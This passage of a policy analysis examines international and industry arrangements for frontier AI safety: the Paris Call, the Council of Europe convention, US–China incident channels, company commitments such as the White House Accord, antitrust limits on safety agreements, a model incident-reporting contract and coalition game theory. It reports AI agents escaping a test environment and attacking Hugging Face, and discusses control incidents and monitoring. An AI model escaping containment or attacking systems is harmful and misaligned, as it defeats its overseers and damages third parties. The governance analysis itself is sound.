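The absence of shared risk limits, which Stanciuc notes, matters most here. A risk limit would be an agreed level of danger at which developers must pause or hold back a model. The Paris Call cites the September appeal as groundwork but leaves out the appeal's idea of capability thresholds. Two laboratories could find that their models give serious help with designing a pathogen, and both could disclose the risk. If one then stopped its project and the other released its model, both would have kept their commitments unless a national standard forbade the release.

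### Early warning in the Paris Call

The declaration's part on incident sharing opens with a general commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. But in the sentence with the details, the signatories only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements, so that incidents are classified in the same way and timely information is shared on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They likewise recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Read strictly, this doesn't oblige anyone even to explore one. News reports make this part sound stronger. ABC Color, which follows the French presidency's communiqué, reports that the signatories committed themselves to strengthening early warning and will study a cooperation mechanism.

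The text also doesn't define a control incident. The term most naturally means that a model has acted outside the limits its operator set, but this could cover anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to one that copies itself onto another company's servers. A usable reporting rule would have to specify which incidents count, when to report them, and to whom. The text does cover reports between companies, between governments, and from companies to governments, which is a fairly complete list of the routes a later rule would need.

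Governments themselves promise little. They recognise that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Their clearest commitment is to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Unlike most of the Call, this commitment can be verified, because anyone can check in a year whether such a channel exists.

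### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to the Call's contents, but that voluntary standards fail unless regulators follow them up. Libnanews reported that the French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions.

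All of this is true, though the leaders could hardly have agreed to a text with sanctions that day. Companies can't be parties to a treaty under the Vienna Convention, and few leaders could have bound their countries without consulting their parliaments. A fairer complaint is that the Call, unlike the Helsinki Final Act, is vague as well as voluntary. A signatory could do almost nothing for years, and nobody could show that it had broken its word. The leaders in Paris could have agreed to open the repository by June, or set a deadline for incident reports, without creating any legal duty.

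A court would probably treat the Call as political, not as binding by accident in the way that the minutes signed by Bahrain's foreign minister in 1990 were. The Call uses the word "commit" repeatedly and has no clause that rules out legal effect. But companies signed the same text as heads of government, the Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement", and the promises are mostly too general for a judge to enforce.

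One strength of the Call is that governments and some leading developers back the same text. The French presidency described it as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to an international response to these risks. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the Call itself cites safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

Britain has taken the clearest follow-up steps so far. At the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented his plan to work through the G20. By 1 December he had asked the UK's AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards and had announced a ministerial committee on AI with himself as chair, according to El Balad's *كندا*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the plan. The G20 could bring in the United States and China, the two governments whose absence hurts the Call most. But it works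 by consensus, so either could block a text there.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty* describes it as the first legally binding international agreement meant to keep AI in line with democratic values. The first ten signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

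Once in force, the convention binds only the states that have ratified it, though people often mistakenly count these signatories as bound. It enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The Council's treaty office keeps the current count. A state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it won't become a party.

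For those that ratify, two articles matter for frontier models. Article 16 obliges each party to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must require testing before a system's first use, "where appropriate". Article 25 obliges the parties to exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on the same three values, "as appropriate". Both articles could apply to an AI agent that disabled a hospital's computers, since this would clearly affect human rights. But a government that had neither required tests nor warned anyone could say it had not thought these steps appropriate, which would be hard to disprove.

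The exemptions in Article 3 weaken the convention further as a tool for frontier safety:

- National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- It does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The general duty to exchange information survives this exemption.
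- Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies they may choose between applying its obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

Most frontier laboratories are private companies, so how the convention treats them depends largely on what each government chooses. The convention's research exemption also covers much of the period before release, when a model may already be acting on real networks. The voluntary Paris Call goes further here, because its shutdown promise explicitly covers training and internal use.

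The parties report on their own implementation of the convention to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations. No court hears complaints under the convention. Like the ozone convention of 1985, it is legally binding, but its terms are imprecise and it gives little authority to outside bodies. Abbott and colleagues would describe this as high obligation with low precision and low delegation. The convention's value may therefore depend on whether the parties later agree on more exact commitments under it.

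Joining is also harder than Engadget suggests when it reports that any country will be eligible if it commits to comply. Under Article 31, a state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting needs an invitation, and all existing parties must consent to it. Any one of them could therefore keep out China, for example.

### The network of AI institutes

A network of government bodies that test AI is already doing some of the technical work proposed in the Paris Call. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In Paris the signatories acknowledged that the network can help make evaluation methods and results more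 comparable across regions.

The network runs joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first trial in 2024 on one of Meta's Llama models. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The joint tests are meant to check the testing methods as much as the model. If two institutes get different scores from one model, they have to find out whether the prompt wording, the settings or the marking caused the difference. Governments need this work before they can sensibly write an exact test into any agreement, particularly because evaluations are still immature, as Scholefield and colleagues describe.

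The network's members have no legal obligations to one another. None of them has to take part in a round of testing, act on a bad result or hold back a model that failed. The institutes also need developers' cooperation to test anything beyond publicly available models, and the first trial used a model that anyone could download. The network's main diplomatic advantage is that the United States was a founding member, while it has still not joined the Paris Call.

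### The US–China channel and the Shenzhen meeting

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The system would let each side flag incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out controls on chip exports, the two countries' most bitter dispute over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

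Five days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington with an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical. The Americans write "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese write AI, but both seem to mean the same technology, so the difference is probably harmless. It matters more that neither version defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that as late as 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

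A communication channel between governments can be useful even without rules requiring them to report incidents. If an AI agent from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, Washington would urgently want to explain that it had not ordered the attack. A government has less reason to call when its own model has failed and no one else has noticed. A duty to report would help in those cases, but neither the United States nor China has accepted one.

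The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US and China to use the next round of talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

The main addition from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November concerned military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be broader than the November 2024 understanding, in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

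There is little evidence for this commitment. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI and that the United States had not yet published its own account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but that is a general aim, not a rule about military operations. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations. The accounts of the meeting don't mention a definition of "major", a threshold for the incident channel or a means of checking either promise.

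Bessent described the understanding while the Geneva weapons conference, where the United States opposed a specific negotiating mandate, was still in session. The United States seems willing to state a principle with China that it doesn't want to negotiate as law with everyone else. Other states can't join the understanding or the channel. They might still benefit if the two countries avoid an accidental war, but they have no right to a warning when an American or Chinese model endangers them.

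### The military AI pledge of February 2026

At a summit in Spain in February, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a pledge on the responsible use of military AI. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China did not endorse it, Asia Financial reported.

The pledge has twenty principles. The signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also agree to share information about how they oversee these systems at home, "where consistent with national security". This differs from sharing incidents, because a country could describe its review procedure in full without disclosing that a weapon had misfired. The pledge is not binding and does not ban military AI.

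Around sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a modest blueprint at the two previous summits, in 2023 and 2024, but only 35 signed this time. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. Several delegates gave the strain between the United States and its European allies as another reason. Because the wording and these relations changed in the same year, it is unclear how many signatures were lost because of the wording. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want restrictions but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries carry on.

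### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States did sign an AI declaration, along with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November came out of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. A News reports that it aims to protect the technologies and infrastructure that AI development needs, including energy, logistics and digital platforms, and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expecting to sign a week later.

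The word "secure" in the declaration's full title refers to security of supply, which means that members can still get chips, minerals and electricity if a rival cuts them off. A country could meet that aim while its laboratories released untested models. The signatories agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The reported aims do not include model evaluations or incident reports. If the declaration works, it may speed up frontier AI development by making supplies of chips, minerals and electricity more reliable.

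The US government stayed out of the Paris Call, which asks developers to submit to outside evaluation. It evidently doesn't object to small-group agreements on AI as such, since it joined the San Francisco agreement, which strengthens its own industry and its partners' access to supplies. Britain and Japan attended the Paris meeting and also signed in San Francisco, so the two kinds of cooperation are compatible, at least for them.

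## Agreements among AI companies

AI companies hold the models, test results and incident logs, so a few of them could start an agreement within weeks, without parliamentary approval. But because companies can't make treaties, their promises need another source of legal force.

### How a company can bind itself

The most direct way for AI companies to bind one another is a contract. If they promise one another to report incidents, they can sue a company that doesn't, provided the terms are definite enough for a court to apply. But courts mostly award money for losses the claimant can prove, and a company would struggle to prove what it lost when a rival failed to report a near miss. The parties can partly solve this by agreeing in advance on the payment for a breach.

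An industry association can require good conduct from its members and expel companies that break its rules, but expulsion harms a company only if membership benefits it.

A company's public safety promise can be legally enforceable, because consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that advertises a safety practice it doesn't follow, if the claim is important enough to affect customers' choices. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices explicitly covers broken codes of conduct, provided the commitment is firm and verifiable, the company has told customers that the code binds it, and the breach is likely to influence what they buy. A statement such as "we test every model before release" might count, but "we aim to be responsible" wouldn't. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson,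 has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Finally, a government can make a promise a condition of a licence. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to require AI companies to hold a public charter, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan as a framework that nobody has introduced as a bill. Government purchasing could have a similar effect. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* reports on a bill that would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute national security risk.

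Three of the four main company arrangements are public promises, and none of the four uses a licence. The three are the Seoul commitments, the White House Accord and the pledges to admit outside evaluators. Each company would presumably carry out its evaluator pledge through a contract with the evaluator. The fourth arrangement is a signed agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Its full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is an enforceable contract.

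### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies accepted a limit on risk, which the Paris Call lacks. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks, define thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not develop or deploy models that exceed them. The group included Chinese and Emirati companies. The list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown to twenty companies by February 2025.

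But each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can treat the same dangerous capability differently, as they can under the Paris Call.

The best independent count covers only the duty to publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, which leaves eight of the twenty without one. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the twelve follow their policies. That would be much harder, because an outsider would have to know what tests a company ran and what it did with the results.

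An earlier promise gives some reason to doubt the Seoul commitments. At the 2023 summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

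### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading developers set up in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members agreed to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or a way to corrupt training data.
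- Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in designing biological weapons, attacking computers or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so the agreement mainly gives members a safe way to share if they want to. The Forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year defining what it covers. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders can't know whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement without seeing the full text.

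The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. That is encouraging, but the update is the Forum's own account and can't show what members didn't share. The three categories cover what a model could do and how people might attack it, but a report that a company's own model has already escaped its test environment doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

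### Evaluators inside the companies

That kind of escape happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, got out of their isolated environment during a security test. Hundreds of them attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the incident in a 12 September essay calling on the industry to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the essay in detail.

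Amodei's first proposal was that each developer give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess the models themselves. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

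Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't dismiss supervisors whose powers come from statute, while an AI company chooses its evaluator and could presumably end the arrangement after an unfavorable report. Even so, an evaluator with daily access could notice things that a company's published documents leave out. No one seems to have independently measured yet how far Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out their pledges.

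Amodei's second proposal was for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on development. This would be a true side agreement, and it would raise the antitrust problems discussed below.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

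1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

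The Accord includes xAI and Nvidia, which are not members of the Forum, and it covers training as well as release. But it creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor whose methods suit it, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. The four clauses, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, set no deadline and don't mention publishing the results, so it is hard to see how an outsider could measure compliance.

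Most of the Accord consists of parallel promises that each company could keep on its own. The exception is an agreement to meet regularly and set safety standards. Because the companies are competitors, they have to consider competition law when they do this.

### Sharing a flaw and delaying a model

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that delays its own model without consulting its rivals has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

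If one laboratory tells another about a jailbreak that works on both their models, the second learns how to repair a safeguard without learning the first one's prices, customers or release plans, and the two compete as hard as before. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls their statement a useful model for AI. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. But the act lapsed for a time in 2025 before Congress extended it temporarily, so it is an unreliable basis for a long-term agreement.

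An agreement to delay a model is different, because customers get a weaker product than competition would have given them. As Holland & Knight explain, a court could treat it as a restriction on output, which includes the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity. A good motive may not protect the companies. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition is dangerous, and that anyone who thinks so should ask Congress to change the law.

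Some antitrust lawyers think a safety agreement could still survive a legal challenge. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets companies accept a limit on competition that a legitimate joint project needs. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the laboratories' own statements made their position harder to defend. He says they could have stressed that they were developing safety protocols together and that slower releases were only a consequence.

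Bergmayer's advice is probably sound but has limits. If three companies agree on a test and each decides alone what to do with a failed result, a court would very likely apply the rule of reason. If they also agree that nobody releases a model that fails, the delay is part of their agreement, whatever they call it. They would then have to show that the test doesn't work without the common delay, which will be hard while the science of testing is this immature.

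On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the owner of Grok) and Google in California, on behalf of paying customers across the country. They allege that the companies made an agreement to slow down when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

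The plaintiffs must first show that applauding an essay amounts to an agreement, which looks doubtful without supporting private messages. They must also prove harm. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better products would otherwise have existed. Even a weak case can make company lawyers very cautious, though, because the companies could spend years handing over internal documents.

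### What the authorities have offered

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, much of which existing law allows, while Amodei also wants companies to coordinate their pace.

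American officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He said in mid-September that the government might update the 2014 guidance to cover AI and would meet any laboratory with a concern, but that nobody had asked for a meeting (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

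No exemption for AI safety agreements seems to have become law by early December 2026, and no official comfort letter for one is publicly known. Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026, but had not issued a replacement by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The closest thing to an exemption is a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Bloomberg's source said that legislators had added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. Nothing in the reports suggests that the proposal would also protect an agreement to delay.

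Without new legislation, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but thought that guidance or such letters would help (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). A serious weakness of these letters is that they don't stop private plaintiffs or state prosecutors from suing.

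The European Commission doesn't appear to have taken a public position on AI safety agreements. EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The closest precedent involves German carmakers that worked together on cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined them about a billion dollars, although they hadn't fixed any prices. An AI safety agreement would have the opposite aim, but the case shows that companies can form an illegal cartel by agreeing to hold back a technology. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were harmless, including common quality standards, and AI companies could ask for similar guidance in advance.

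### A 72-hour rule for three companies

Suppose companies A, B and C sign a contract to report loss-of-control incidents to one another within 72 hours. They define such an incident as a model accessing a system without permission or evading an attempt to stop it.

The first problem is deciding when the 72 hours begin. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI announced on the 21st that they were its own. If the 72 hours begin with the incident, they can run out before the company knows anything has happened. If they begin when the company is certain, a slow investigation delays the deadline. The contract should probably start them when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident, and allow for first reports being incomplete and sometimes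 wrong.

| The report includes | The report leaves out |
|---|---|
| How the model got out and which safeguard failed | Release dates and training plans |
| Technical traces, such as network addresses and malicious files | Users' names and chat logs |
| Whether copies are still running and how staff stopped the others | Customers, prices and costs |
| Whether other companies' models may have the same flaw | Whether the company will delay the model |

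The last item in the right-hand column matters most for competition law. B and C may respond to A's report however they like, but each has to decide alone. If the three companies discuss who will pause and for how long, they have gone beyond sharing information about a flaw and are jointly delaying a model.

Incident reports will still reveal some commercially sensitive information. If company A reports that an unreleased model escaped during training, companies B and C learn that A has a new model and something about what it can do. A neutral intermediary could remove the model's identity and pass on the rest. If the incident exposes a flaw in someone else's software, A should warn the software's owner before giving B and C enough detail to exploit the flaw.

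Enforcement would be weak without extra provisions. B could sue A for a late report, but it would first have to find out about the incident. It also might not want a court case that exposes its own incidents. A better contract would let an outside auditor compare each company's internal incident log with the reports it sent. It would also set a fixed payment for late reports and expel a company for hiding an incident. The FTC could act only if the companies had advertised the arrangement to customers and then failed to follow it. Companies may also worry that a frank report will become evidence against them. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing.

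Non-members, such as company D, whose model may have the same flaw, and the hospital whose network A's model entered, learn nothing unless the contract provides for it. The contract should require A to warn victims immediately and to publish a short summary once it has fixed the flaw. It should also admit any developer that meets objective conditions, because withholding safety information from a smaller rival could create a separate antitrust problem.

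Governments would learn about the incident only through other rules. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. So for most incidents in California, A's competitors could know almost two weeks before the state does. Copying the authorities on each report would take the companies little effort and remove most of that objection.

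### From company rules to public law

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities would trigger which precautions. By May 2024, sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to each write one. Such frameworks have since entered public law in several ways.

The EU's code of practice fills in most of the details of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, civil society and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for a framework much like the ones companies promised in Seoul and sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way.

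Technical standards may later replace the code. European standards bodies, whose committees include many industry experts, write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Statutes can also copy company practice directly. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is far from certain to pass. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of its two sponsors was rewriting it in November and might continue without the other.

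Prosecutors and courts can give a voluntary text some force without a new statute. In December the Justice Department cited the White House Accord in guidance on how companies should control their AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Courts may also consider an industry's own standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (Schildkraut, 2026) suggests they might use the Accord this way.

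An obvious objection to these agreements is that they let companies write their own rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, argued that a "small group of commercially aligned companies" can't write the rules for such an important technology behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere was among the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments, so he evidently doesn't object to joint commitments as such. He worries that large developers will choose tests that they can easily afford but newcomers can't. A company that helps set a safety threshold can also influence whether a competitor's model passes it.

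Defenders of letting AI companies help write the rules usually argue that only developers know enough about frontier models to write workable ones, and that public bodies still decide which to adopt. The EU's code supports this, since independent experts drafted it and the Commission had to approve it. The argument is strong for testing methods and report formats, where practical experience matters and a regulator can fairly easily correct a bad choice. It is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because that isn't a technical question and the people who bear the risk are mostly not the company's customers. Both the EU's code and California's law largely leave this decision to the developer. Under California's law, a company that writes a vaguer framework even lowers its risk of a fine.

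## When a group smaller than all is enough

A group of states or companies can be free to make an agreement and still achieve nothing if the danger comes from someone who hasn't joined. How much this matters depends on the agreement's goal. Three members are enough to do useful work on testing, but keeping a known dangerous model off the internet requires every developer that can build one to take part.

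### What each new member adds

Shared test methods improve with each new member. If the British and Singaporean institutes work out how to measure a model's skill at hacking, and the Japanese institute adds tests in Japanese, everyone has better tests, and non-members can't undo the work. Outsiders can use published methods without paying for them, but developing the methods costs little, and a few governments may be happy to pay for it anyway.

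Holding back a dangerous model is different. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that gives real help with making a pathogen. If nine hold it back and the tenth publishes its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a trained model, the nine have given up revenue for almost no benefit. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant determines the result.

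Much of the restraint that people want from AI developers helps even if only some of them adopt it. Usually nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, and each developer that takes care removes part of the risk. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk is about 18%. If five of them become perfectly safe, it falls to just under 10%. The figures are invented, but they show that restraint by some developers becomes useless only when the others can, and probably will, release the same dangerous model.

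Confidential incident reports are a club good, since members can keep outsiders from reading them. This gives developers a reason to join, which published test methods don't. But an outside developer that never hears about a flaw is more likely to suffer from it, and its runaway model may then attack the members' own computers. Members should probably send urgent warnings to everybody, even though this makes membership less valuable, and keep the technical detail and follow-up help for themselves.

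### Why five states stop at five

The usual explanation for why such groups stay small comes from environmental economics. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no third party can enforce, so a state takes part only while it benefits. He found that these treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Twenty identical states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 4.5 and gives a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 3.5. If *k* states restrain their developers, each of them gets *k* − 4.5, and each outsider gets *k*.

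States first decide whether to join the agreement. Once the members know how many have joined, they restrain themselves only if this leaves them better off than they would be with no restraint at all.

| States that restrain | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 62 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 77.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 93 |
| 19 | 14.5 | 19 | 294.5 |
| 20 | 15.5 | – | 310 |

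Four members would each lose 0.5, so they don't go ahead and everyone gets nothing. Five members each gain 0.5. If one left, the other four would give up too and the leaver's payoff would fall to zero, so it stays. An outsider gets 5 without doing anything and would get only 1.5 as the sixth member, so it stays out.

Larger groups shrink because members gain by leaving. In a group of twelve, each member gets 7.5, but a member that leaves gets 11, because the remaining eleven still gain from continuing to cooperate. Members keep leaving until five remain, and the world gets a quarter of what it could have had.

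Surprisingly, if each member gives up 1.5 through restraint instead of 4.5, the stable group shrinks from five to two. The group of five held together because a single departure would have ended the agreement. When restraint requires giving up less, the others continue without the member who leaves, so nobody has to fear leaving. The total net gain is then 37 out of a possible 370. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls the general result depressing: cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the most.

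### A benefit that only members get

Now suppose each member also receives a benefit that outsiders can't have. A state that joins gives up 4.5 and gets 1 back from its own restraint, a net loss of 3.5. If the members-only benefit is worth more than 3.5, a state gains by joining, however many others have joined. With a benefit of 4, the sixth member gets 5.5, compared with 5 if it stays out. Every state, including the first to join, gains 0.5 by joining, so all twenty join.

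This assumes that the benefit is the same at every group size, which is wrong for incident reports, because a lone member has none to exchange and a group of three has few. Suppose instead that each member's reports are worth 0.5 to every other member. The stable group then has only four members, who get 1 each while outsiders get 4. A fifth state would get only 2.5 by joining, so it stays out. But once eight states are in, the ninth gets 8.5 by joining and 8 by staying out, and every state after it also gains by joining.

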